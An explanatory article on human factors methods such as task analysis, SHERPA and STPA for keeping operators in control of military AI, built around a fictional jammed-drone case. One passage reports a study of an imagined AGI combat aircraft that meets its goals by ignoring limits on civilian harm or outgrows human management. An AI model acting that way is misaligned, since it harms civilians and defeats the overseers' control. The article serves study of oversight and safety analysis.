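# Human factors methods for keeping people in control of military AI

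## What human control of military AI requires of the operator

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and each other. Armed forces have used its methods since the Second World War, first on cockpits and radar screens, and now on artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out objects in images, ranks targets, steers drones or answers an analyst's questions. They use these methods to find out whether the people who are responsible for such a system can understand it, judge its output and change what it does. Governments and researchers usually discuss these abilities as human control. The person who needs them most is the operator, who uses or supervises the system during a mission.

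### The systems at issue

Much military AI is used for work away from weapons, such as the personnel management, maintenance and logistics that Schraagen lists in *Bounded Autonomy*. The debate about control mostly concerns a varied group of systems closer to a decision to use force. Target recognition software marks a vehicle in drone video as a probable tank. A decision support system ranks, classifies or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. It might, for example, list the ten vehicles in a district most likely to carry rocket launchers. A supervised drone flies a search pattern by itself while an operator watches the feed and can call it back. The Harpy, a loitering munition, needs no further input after launch. It circles until it detects a radar that fits its programmed criteria, then dives into the radar, destroying both. Intelligence analysts also use chatbots, which run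 on large language models, for work such as condensing a week of field reports to one page. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep, cites preliminary evidence that language models have produced overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations.

AI and autonomy are separate properties. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, notes that a weapon with AI in it is usually not an autonomous weapon, because the AI performs one or a few functions and people perform the rest. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, date from the 1970s and contain no AI, as Schraagen notes. Yet they meet the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention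 by an operator. The crew sets minimum and maximum values for speed and angle of approach and switches the gun on. The gun then fires on anything within those limits, including a friendly aircraft. The operator's role depends on which functions the machine performs and which are left to people, whether or not the machine contains AI.

### The working description and its six dimensions

HFM-330, a research task group under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel, spent about four years studying what control over military AI systems consists of. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the group's working description. People have control when they can make informed choices "in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about a desired effect or to prevent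 an undesired one, immediately or later. An earlier version, by Boardman and Butcher, tied control to "the best possible operational outcomes". The newer wording gives prevention equal standing, which matters for testing. An operator who lets a good system run for a whole exercise and stops it once, correctly, has exercised control, but that one stop would hardly change average mission performance.

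The six dimensions came from an exploratory team that preceded the task group. They apply, for example, to an operator in a command post whose software flags vehicles in drone video as probable launchers and requests approval to strike.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which the operator can pick from all the available courses of action. It is narrow if the screen offers only "approve" and "reject" when a good officer might also send a second drone for a closer look or wait until the vehicle leaves the village. The operator's ability to influence the system depends on functions for changing its behaviour, either live or through limits set beforehand, such as a line on the map beyond which it may not search. The operator also needs enough time to take in the information, decide, and act before the effect occurs.

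The remaining dimensions concern knowledge. The operator needs an accurate enough understanding of the situation, such as whether a village is holding a market that day. They also need to know the system's present state, the source and quality of its information, and the grounds for its recommendation. For example, a flag based on a single image from two hours ago deserves less weight than one based on live video, but the operator can weigh them differently only if they can see what each is based on. Finally, the operator needs to be able to predict how the system will behave in other circumstances, such as in fog or when a column of farm trucks covered with tarpaulins drives past.

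Boardman and McNeish stress that all six dimensions come in degrees and that control changes as the operation does. The operator in the example may have plenty of control at nine in the morning and very little at ten, when the number of flags has tripled. The scheme's weakness is that it repeatedly uses the word "sufficient" without giving a threshold. When the NATO group drafted sample requirements from the dimensions, it left blanks for the measurable criteria. The right figures depend on the task, the enemy and the people, so no definition could supply them in advance, and someone has to find them by observing and measuring operators at work.

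The legal paper *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides control into five elements: awareness, weaponeering (the choice of weapon and settings for a given target), context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness and predictability overlap heavily with the NATO list. Accountability is not on that list, perhaps because it is an arrangement around the operator rather than something the operator can do. Kwik's framework does not list time as a separate element, which human factors specialists would consider a serious gap.

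Human factors had terms for much of this long before anyone put AI into a targeting system. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Workload is the demand of a task relative to the person's capacity to meet it. Trust is the belief that one can depend on a system in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is the observable use of the system or acceptance of its advice. An operator may distrust a program and still use it because the shift is short-handed. Calibration is how closely trust or reliance matches the system's performance in the current conditions.

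### In, on and out of the loop

Policy discussions tend to describe the operator's role in terms of a control loop. A person in the loop has to act before the system can, so a weapon fires only on a human command. When a person is on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and steps in when needed, which is called supervisory control. When people are out of the loop, the system runs from activation to effect and nobody can intervene, as with the Harpy. At the time of writing, Schraagen could name only one other possible operational case, the Saker Scout, a drone that reportedly identifies 64 types of military object.

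In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the image of a loop helps with simpler, linear systems. DiNapoli says the image appeals partly because people who can find their place in or on the loop feel assured that a human is involved enough to be accountable.

Supervisory control is the standard model in the research literature, but it cannot work in many situations. An enemy can jam the link, a missile may arrive faster than a person can react, or one operator may have more drones or data than anyone could handle. Boardman and McNeish conclude that prior control may then be the only feasible kind. In prior control, people set limits on place, time, targets and behaviour before the system acts. A commander might confine a drone to one valley between two and four in the morning, permit it to attack only air-defence radars, and order it to break off if it loses its position fix.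 The people who set these limits have to foresee the legal and moral complications that an operator would otherwise deal with on the spot, such as an ambulance convoy entering the valley during those hours.

Prior control also divides the work among many people. Schraagen reports from Ekelhof's research that planned targeting can occupy hundreds of people for months. The operator sees only the end of this process. The task group's December 2025 report, NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, therefore classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. Human factors researchers treat the people, technology, procedures and organisation involved as a single sociotechnical system.

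Schraagen thinks that human control before a weapon is activated is often enough. He distinguishes "mission autonomy", in which humans decide what a system should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", the machine's freedom within those constraints. Following Cummings, he suggests that a Tomahawk missile, which no operator steers directly, could comply with the law of war better than a weapon controlled by an exhausted operator with seconds to decide. The philosopher Eggert objects that control before activation hardly shows that control is unnecessary afterwards. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine still selects the individuals, and it may not be clear why it selected one person and not another. Schraagen replies that such a weapon has not been properly tested and that no commander would accept it.

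That answer relies almost entirely on testing, and in the same chapter Schraagen acknowledges how much testing can miss. He imagines a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an ally's AI system. The experts confirm that they have tested it thoroughly, but the test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and under time pressure the commander may not get an explanation good enough to justify trusting it. Prior control is therefore only as good as people's ability to predict the system, the dimension that war disrupts most.

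### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons use the term "nominal human control" for control that exists only on paper. Boardman and McNeish explain it as including a person mainly to satisfy a policy, when that person has too little time, understanding or means to affect the outcome.

Human control can become a formality without anyone intending it. Suppose the software in a command post sends its operator 120 recommendations an hour, or one every thirty seconds, and a proper check (open the image, compare it with yesterday's, ask whether friendly units are nearby) takes four minutes. The operator can check only fifteen an hour. They must either reject the other 105 unseen, which defeats the purpose of the software and will displease the commander, or approve them unseen. If they approve them, a human has approved every strike and nobody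 has broken a rule, even though most of the recommendations were never checked.

If one of the 105 turns out to be a bus, the log shows the operator's name next to the approval. In a 2019 paper, Elish called this position the moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car buckles to absorb the force of a crash, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

More time would help, but it would not necessarily solve the problem. Even an operator who has all four minutes can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Operators' skills can also fade. Schraagen cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on deskilling, the loss of the abilities people need to take back control after a long time out of the loop, and Endsley's "automation conundrum", the idea that better automation makes a successful human takeover less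 likely. This is a particular problem for supervisory control, because the supervisor is there to intervene but gets almost no practice at it when the system is reliable.

Some researchers have concluded that the lone supervisor is the wrong model. In human-machine teaming, people and machines pursue the same goal and coordinate their actions, and designers decide which tasks go to whom (function allocation). Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, observe that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the older model, in which a human supervises a high-performing machine doing a well-defined task. Much of the interest in teaming, however, comes from the hope of better performance, which is different from control. Schraagen notes that neither the US National Academies' 2021 review of human-AI teaming nor the recent experiments address the moral, ethical or legal side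 of military decisions, with work done for NATO as the notable exception.

### Why states disagree over "meaningful human control"

The organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", which remains the most widely used term. Kwik and a number of states argue that it is too ambiguous, with no unifying theory behind it, to serve as a tool for making law. Many alternatives have been proposed, but they have not resolved the disagreement. Boardman and McNeish list four verbs, five adjectives and nine nouns in circulation (such as "preserving", "sufficient" and "agency"), which can be combined into 180 different phrases. The United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

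Some of this is a matter of preferred wording. But a strict reading of meaningful control would affect weapons that states already own, and Schraagen takes the clearest example from the legal scholar Crootof. If meaningful control required full awareness of the target area and the means to call off an attack quickly, it would rule out entire classes of precision-guided munitions, along with the naval guns described above. Crootof worries that civilian deaths could then rise. A state with such weapons in service presumably has a reason to prefer "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch, to "control", which sounds more like operating the weapon directly. The amount of human involvement needed also depends on whether the rule is meant to ensure compliance with existing law, a higher ethical standard or military effectiveness.

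Diplomacy has not resolved this. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) previewed a November 2026 conference in Geneva where states would discuss the possible basis of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had produced no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Testers can use the six dimensions before states agree on the wording of a treaty, which is a practical advantage because armed forces are already putting AI systems into service.

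### What can test each dimension

A policy that requires a human in the loop assigns a person a step in a procedure. An inspector can confirm compliance by reading the procedure or by checking that the weapon will not fire without a keystroke. The requirement covers only part of one of the six dimensions, the ability to influence the system, because the operator can refuse but may have no way to redirect the system or narrow its search. These checks don't show how long the operator has to decide or what they know when they press the key, so the operator with 120 recommendations an hour would pass.

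Schraagen writes that putting someone in or even on the loop is "a far cry" from meaningful human control, given the speed of modern combat and the effects of workload, fatigue and stress on decisions. Umbrello, whose work Boardman and McNeish cite, argues that a supervisor who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does, and would then have no good basis for intervening.

Showing that control exists requires evidence on each dimension, collected from people doing the work. Van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, and three colleagues have proposed analysis, design and evaluation methods for this purpose. Boardman and McNeish expect that many acceptance tests, which a system must pass before a force takes it into service, will involve users working with the system, live or in simulation.

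Most human factors methods for keeping people in control of military AI are older than the AI systems themselves. Task analysis breaks work into goals, steps and the conditions under which people carry out each step. Cognitive task analysis identifies the cues, knowledge and judgements behind skilled decisions. Accident analysis traces a failure back to the conditions that produced it.

| Dimension | What a test has to find out | Methods that can test it |
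|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Which options would an experienced officer consider, and which of them does the system allow? | Cognitive task analysis with experts; task analysis of the interface |
| Ability to influence the system | Can the operator stop, redirect or restrict it, and do the limits hold? | Task analysis; acceptance tests with deliberate faults; accident analysis |
| Time | Can the operator understand, decide and act before the effect occurs? | Task analysis with timings; workload measures; response times in simulation |
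| Understanding of the situation | Does the operator's picture match what is really happening? | Measures of situation awareness during a simulated mission |
| Understanding of the system | Does the operator know its state, its sources and when its advice is weak? | Questions about the system's state; trust questionnaires; records of reliance on good and bad advice |
| Ability to predict the system | Can the operator say beforehand what it will do in new conditions? | Prediction questions before the system acts; interviews about mental models; trials in unfamiliar conditions |

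Trust questionnaires appear in only one row of the table, and even there they must be paired with another measure, because an operator's confidence means little unless it is compared with how often the system was right. Freedom of choice is probably the hardest dimension to test. Operators do not report the absence of an option that never occurred to them, so the table lists expert review for this dimension. A strong result in one row cannot make up for a failure in another, so the conditions of the trial matter as much as the choice of method. For example, at ten recommendations an hour, the operator in the command post would have had six minutes for each four-minute check, and the trial would have revealed no problem.

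## Task analysis: dividing the work and predicting where control can fail

An operator may have enough time and information for one step of a mission but too little for the next, so a test of human control has to start from a description of the steps. Task analysts write this description, and design teams use it to divide the steps between people and the machine and to look for points where control could fail.

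The standard method, hierarchical task analysis, dates from the 1960s, when Annett, Duncan and others developed it to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies recorded a worker's movements, which reveal little about the work of someone who watches an automatic process and occasionally makes a hard decision. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) starts with goals instead of activities, since people doing complex work reach the same goal in different ways. Annett also distinguishes analysis from description, because an analyst has to find where performance can fail and suggest a remedy.

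### A drone operator whose signal fails

A fictional case in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) suits task analysis well. An experienced drone operator is supporting an outnumbered battalion. Her drones carry explosive charges that can stop an armoured personnel carrier, and she flies them using video from their cameras. Jamming often cuts the link between operator and drone, and most drones are useless without it. Her newest drone therefore has software that can track a vehicle and finish the attack by itself. She is using it in the field for the third time.

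The software cannot tell friend from foe, because both armies use similar equipment and the drone has limited processing power. The operator therefore makes sure autonomous engagement is off while the drone crosses her own lines. A teammate watches the same video, looks out for enemy drones, and passes on information from a fixed-wing drone high above. Several carriers are moving fast, throwing up dust, and approaching a point where they could drop off infantry. Her video keeps degrading and recovering, and another operator has just lost the link during a manual attack.

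She switches on autonomous engagement. Her teammate tells her the carriers are still some distance from friendly troops, so she confirms the one she is tracking and flies the drone towards it. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. She does not know what the drone is doing until her teammate, who still has the other drone's feed, tells her that the carrier has stopped.

### Building her hierarchy

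The analyst first decides what the analysis is for and gets the people concerned to agree on the goal. They may start with different aims: the battalion commander wants the carrier stopped, the operator also wants to be certain that her drone will not hit her own side, and a legal adviser would add protecting any civilians nearby. If the goal leaves out one of these aims, nobody will look for the steps needed to achieve it.

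Next, the analyst splits the goal into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller ones, drawing on observation, interviews, manuals, accident records and simulations. A plan at each level gives the order. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on conditions, or several tasks at once, and this mission contains all three. An analyst working from the Agency's story might write:

- **0. Stop an enemy carrier without harming friendly troops or civilians.** *Plan: do 1, 2 and 3 in order. If 3 ends in a decision to attack, do 4, then 5.*
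  - **1. Cross friendly lines safely.** *Plan: do 1.1, then 1.2 and 1.3 together.*
    - 1.1 Check that autonomous engagement is off
    - 1.2 Fly to the target area
    - 1.3 Watch the signal and the sky
  - **2. Find the target.** *Plan: do in order.*
    - 2.1 Get the carriers' position from the teammate
    - 2.2 Find them in the video
    - 2.3 Check that the tracked vehicle is hostile
  - **3. Choose how to attack.** *Plan: repeat 3.1 to 3.3 as the carriers approach, then do 3.4.*
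    - 3.1 Judge whether the link will last
    - 3.2 Judge whether the software can follow the vehicle through the dust
    - 3.3 Check that friendly troops and civilians are clear
    - 3.4 Choose a manual attack, an autonomous attack, waiting or turning back
  - **4. Attack.** *Plan: for a manual attack, do 4.3. For an autonomous attack, do 4.1 to 4.3. Do 4.4 at any time if people are no longer clear.*
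    - 4.1 Switch on autonomous engagement
    - 4.2 Confirm the tracked vehicle as the target
    - 4.3 Fly towards it while the link lasts
    - 4.4 Break off the attack
  - **5. Find out what happened.** *Plan: do in order.*
    - 5.1 Get the result from the teammate
    - 5.2 Decide whether to send another drone

Each line at the lowest level is an operation. The analyst records its goal, the input that starts it, the action, and the feedback the operator uses to judge whether it worked. For 4.2, the input is a request on the operator's screen, the action is to compare the tracked vehicle with her teammate's report and press a button, and the feedback is whatever the screen shows next. The analyst cannot complete the entry for 4.4 because, once the link is lost, the operator can't send commands to the drone or receive anything from it. The Agency lists the inability to abort the final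 approach among the system's drawbacks.

An analyst could keep splitting steps forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to stop when more detail would not change the design, the training or whatever else the analysis is for. Annett's more specific rule is to stop when the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost is acceptable. Suppose one drone in five loses its link on the way to the target area and is lost. The expected loss is 0.2 drones per flight, which the battalion may well accept. Suppose also that on one flight in 2,000 the operator leaves autonomous engagement on and the drone hits a friendly vehicle, which the commander considers as bad as losing 10,000 drones. That expected loss is equivalent to five drones per flight, 25 times as much. The analyst can therefore leave "fly to the target area" as one line but should split step 1.1 further, to cover where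 the mode appears on the screen, when the operator looks at it and what could switch autonomous engagement on by accident.

The idea of looking for the largest source of failure goes back to work by Chapanis in 1951. If the errors of a system's parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots$$

If tracking contributes an error of three metres and steering an error of one metre, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Halving the tracking error reduces it to 3.25, whereas eliminating the steering error only reduces it to 9. This sum assumes the errors are independent, but in electronic warfare they are probably correlated. The same jammer can spoil the picture, cut the link and give the operator more to worry about, so several steps fail together and the sum underestimates the total variance.

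### Who does each step

*Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) includes function allocation among the method's established uses. Designers can assign each operation to the person or machine that does it better. Amy Pritchett, in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, argues that in tightly coupled systems they also have to coordinate the roles of people and machines.

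Interdependence analysis is one way to do this. For each operation, the team works out who performs it, who could help or take over, and what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Drake and colleagues used it in a US Naval Postgraduate School project on a strike and reconnaissance mission involving a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground control station. For the Agency's drone operator, part of the analysis might look like this:

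| Operation | Who does it | Who can back them up | What each must know about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Check that autonomous engagement is off | Operator | Software, if it blocks the mode over friendly lines | The operator always sees the current mode; the software has an up-to-date map of the lines |
| 2.3 Check that the vehicle is hostile | Operator | Teammate, using the fixed-wing drone | Both see which vehicle the drone is tracking |
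| 3.2 Judge whether the software can follow it | Operator | Software, if it can estimate its own chance of success | The operator sees the estimate and what lowers it, such as dust |
| 4.3 Fly the final approach | Operator, then software | Software backs up the operator; nobody backs up the software | The operator knows when the software takes over and what it does if it loses the vehicle |
| 5.1 Get the result | Teammate | Nobody, if the fixed-wing drone is gone | The teammate knows which vehicle she attacked |

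The backup in 4.3 works in only one direction. The table also shows more clearly than the story that the fixed-wing drone supports the check on the target, the check on friendly troops and the report of the result. If the enemy shoots it down, the operator loses help with all three at once.

Designers can also start from known arrangements. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five and what each requires of the people in control. In real-time control, one person steers or supervises the machine and needs good situation awareness. In distributed real-time control, a team shares the work. A Reaper drone, for example, has a pilot and a sensor operator, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each of them may understand only part of the situation,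 but together they need to understand all of it.

Prior control depends on foresight, which van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness. For example, a planner might send a drone to photograph a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone encounters a funeral procession, the planner may have lost control even though the drone followed the plan exactly. The Harpy's limited loitering time makes prediction easier, because its users need to think only two hours ahead.

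In goal-based control, the person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions, so the person must also understand how the machine chooses. The fictional film *Slaughterbots* shows tiny drones that use photographs of people's faces to hunt them. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that an operator could predict how such drones would treat lookalikes, bystanders or a half-hidden face, so they conclude that the drones would not be sufficiently controllable. Their fifth pattern, human-machine teaming, depends on trust that people build by working with the machine. They judged that AI was not yet good enough for teaming, but they wrote before the current generation of models.

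They recommend real-time control for unpredictable and risky tasks, and the other patterns when a poor link, the need for radio silence or a similar constraint makes real-time control impractical. The drone operator's task is unpredictable and risky, but her link is poor, so no pattern suits her mission well. She starts with distributed real-time control, shared with her teammate, and switches to another pattern when the video cuts out.

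The Agency does not say whether a drone that loses its target tries to find the same vehicle again or looks for another, and the pattern she changes to depends on this. If the drone can attack only the confirmed carrier, she has exercised prior control over a very short period, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If it can choose another vehicle, she has in effect given it the goal of hitting a carrier, and she needs to know how it recognises one. She presses the same buttons in either case, so she cannot tell from the interface alone how much she has delegated.

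### Predicting errors with SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, takes the lowest level of the hierarchy and looks for mistakes one step at a time. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, a guide part-funded by Britain's Ministry of Defence, set out the procedure. The analyst first classifies each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection between alternatives or a communication. Each class has its own list of possible errors, and the analyst keeps the credible ones. For every credible error the analyst records the consequence, whether someone could recover from it, how likely and how critical it is, and a remedy. Here is one example of each class from the drone mission:

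| Step | Error type | What goes wrong | Consequence and chance of recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Check | She skips the check because she is under fire | One safeguard against hitting friendly troops is gone; she can recover if she notices the mode in time | Lock the mode until the drone has passed a line on the map |
| 2.1 | Communication | Her teammate says "the lead vehicle" and she takes it to mean another one | She tracks the wrong carrier; she can recover until she confirms it | Let the teammate mark the vehicle on her screen |
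| 3.1 | Retrieval | She reads the signal strength but misses that it is falling | She attacks manually and loses the drone; no recovery | Show the trend and where the link is likely to fail |
| 3.4 | Selection | She chooses an autonomous attack in dust too thick for the software | The drone misses or follows something else; no recovery after the link fails | Show an estimate of the chance of a hit in these conditions |
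| 4.2 | Action | She presses "confirm" just as the tracking box jumps to a neighbouring vehicle | The drone attacks the wrong vehicle; she can recover only while the link lasts | Freeze the image and have her confirm that exact vehicle |

The Agency also recommends estimating the drone's ability to hit its target, as in the remedy for 3.4. The estimate would have to be accurate in dust and under jamming. Otherwise the remedy would replace a selection error with misplaced confidence in the estimate.

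SHERPA's recovery column is particularly useful for human control. Errors in steps 3.4 and 4.2 can no longer be corrected once the link fails, and the enemy partly controls when that happens. An extra second spent on confirmation may therefore help more than a better abort button, which would not work without the link.

SHERPA is much less useful for predicting failures that occur even when everyone does each step correctly. Suppose the operator confirms the right carrier, the link fails, and an ambulance pulls up beside the carrier ten seconds later. She has made no error for an analyst to enter in the table, but people may die because nobody can stop the drone.

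### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) was designed for problems like this. Its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (2018) by Leveson and Thomas. STPA rests on STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a matter of adequate control. Parts that all work as designed can still interact to cause an accident.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent, such as the deaths of friendly soldiers or civilians, or mission failure. The analyst then draws the control structure, with the commander at the top, the operator and her teammate below, and the drone's software at the bottom. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

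For each command, the analyst then considers how it could be unsafe. Leveson's slides in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024) give four types, which apply to the operator's authorisation of an autonomous attack as follows:

| Type of unsafe command | Example from the drone mission |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | She authorises the attack with friendly vehicles nearby, and the software cannot tell them from the enemy's |
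| Withheld when it is necessary | She continues by hand, loses the link and fails to stop the carrier, as the other operator did |
| Too early or too late | She authorises it before the software has a steady track, or after the link has failed, so that the command never arrives |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The software hands control back when the link returns for a second; or the authorisation remains valid after the carrier has vanished in the dust |

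An authorisation that lasts too long is hard to find with SHERPA, because the operator gave it correctly and did nothing afterwards. The command to abort is simpler to analyse, because the operator has no way to send it after the link fails, however urgent the need becomes.

Drawing the control structure also exposes missing feedback. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, found that air traffic controllers had no way of knowing when other aircraft had left their flight plans. The controllers could therefore clear an aircraft to continue when it was unsafe. The drone operator has a similar problem when her video cuts out. She does not know whether the cause is jamming, distance or a fault, and each would give her a different reason to worry about the drone.

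Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could arise and writes constraints to prevent it. The authorisation could expire if the software loses the confirmed carrier for more than a set time. The commander could also decide before take-off whether a drone without a link should continue, hover, abort or destroy itself. The Agency reaches much the same conclusion and calls prior control a "human-before-the-loop approach".

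STPA can also come before function allocation. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) first uses it to identify the responsibilities involved in operating an aircraft safely, then compares ways of dividing them between pilot and automation. This order makes it harder for engineers to leave the pilot with whatever they could not automate.

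Analysts can use the two kinds of method together. In *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues linked steps from a hierarchical task analysis to unsafe commands from STPA, added cybersecurity threats, and derived requirements from all three. The team, funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, found security measures that increased workload during urgent tasks. For example, requiring a password before every autonomous attack might protect a captured control station but take up the seconds in which the drone operator still has a link. The team applied its process to a sample defence specification and reviewed the output only for completeness and traceability, so nobody yet knows whether the requirements improve an operator's performance.

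### When two controllers misunderstand each other

Ordinary STPA is strongest at analyzing the relationship between a controller and the thing it controls, but military teams contain several decision-makers who must also coordinate with one another. In the drone case, the teammate remarks that the carriers are still far from friendly troops. If the teammate means this only as an observation but the operator takes it as clearance to attack, each may think the other has checked for civilians.

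Kip Johnson extended STPA to cover such problems in a 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. Analysts using the extension, STPA-Coordination, check nine elements, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied it to teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, published in the January 2026 volume of *Safety Science*.

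The most detailed figures come from an earlier thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy for Air Dominance* (Pennington, 2024), which studied a "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter. The thesis identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. These are counts of possible problems and suggestions, and they do not show how many accidents the changes would prevent.

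Norwegian defence researchers have since tried the method on people flying real drones. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied a five-day certification course in which operators managed up to three drones. Trainees alternated between the roles of mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled matters such as launches and batteries. The researchers analysed two sessions from 1 February 2024, one interrupted by strong gusts and the other flown under low cloud, using voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefs.

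Trainees sometimes could not tell whether an instruction was an order or a peer's suggestion, especially just after swapping roles, and this delayed their work. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes so frequent that operators missed other cues. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when links failed or batteries ran low, but operators were still unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task.

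Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer signs of who has authority, better filtering of alerts and training with more dynamic scenarios. They conclude that the constraints and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity of authority. However, they give no measurements from before and after the changes, so this improvement is less well supported than the problems they observed.

### Breaking the purposes of a system

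Work domain analysis starts a level above tasks and commands. The analyst maps what a system is for, the values people judge it by, the functions that serve those values, and the equipment that carries out the functions. Links between the levels show why each item exists and how the system achieves it. In the "broken nodes" version, the analyst imagines that one item has failed and traces the effects along the links.

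Breaking the drone's "camera" node makes the software lose its target, as expected. If the "avoid harm to friendly troops" node breaks, the drone still flies, tracks and hits vehicles as well as before, and it may even destroy more carriers. A test of its technical performance could therefore miss the problem.

In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied the method to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's). They found that the most critical risks came from the AI pursuing its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance. Such an aircraft might, for example, complete a strike on time by ignoring a limit on civilian harm.

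The study cannot establish how likely this is, because the analysts imagined both the aircraft and its failures. But it can help testers decide what to test. If the worst failures involve a capable system neglecting a value, they will not be revealed by trials that count only hits and misses, or by a task analysis whose top goal mentions only the target.

### How reliable the predictions are

All these methods depend on the analyst's judgement. The 2003 review by Salmon and colleagues found that methods using error lists, such as SHERPA, are typically the quickest and most sensitive way to predict errors. But different analysts often predict different errors for the same task, and the same analyst may get different results when repeating the analysis later.

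STPA's structure does not eliminate this problem. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured how consistently analysts using STPA and two other systems methods repeated their own results, and how well those results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

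A comparison by McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, was more favourable. STPA had the highest hit rate of four methods, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of success and error:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

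*TP* and *FP* are the true and false positives, and *TN* and *FN* are the true and false negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a reference list contains 40 real risks and 60 harmless items, and an analyst flags 30 of the risks and 15 of the harmless items, the hit rate is 75%, the false alarm rate is 25% and the coefficient is about 0.49.

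Only one analyst applied each method in that comparison, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was skilled. A deeper problem for studies of this kind is that the reference list is also someone's analysis. If an analyst finds a real danger that the list's writers overlooked, it counts as a false alarm. This matters more for military AI than for heavy lifting, because even the experts who write the list have little experience with a new system.

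Using several analysts probably helps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that Net-HARMS, one of the methods in Hulme's study, had high validity when they pooled participants' results. If three analysts each find 60% of the risks independently, together they find about 94%. But analysts with the same training tend to miss the same risks, so the real gain will be smaller, and pooling also combines their false alarms.

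It also takes time. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, recorded spending 54 hours modelling their loyal wingman analysis in systems engineering software, and the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system. That adds little to the work of developing an aircraft, but a lot to the work of developing a small drone whose tracking software changes every few weeks. The European Defence Agency warns that new versions of the AI may behave differently. If they do, part of the analysis must be repeated.

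Task analysis is hardest for work that does not exist yet. Annett suggests studying a comparable system already in use, since few designs are completely new. For the autonomous drone, analysts could learn from manual drones where links fail and how often operators hit moving vehicles, but almost nothing about whether operators can judge how likely the software is to succeed in dust. People also change how they work when they get a new tool. Once operators know that a drone can finish an attack alone, they may start attacking from farther away or through heavier jamming, and the analyst's hierarchy would then no longer match the missions they fly.

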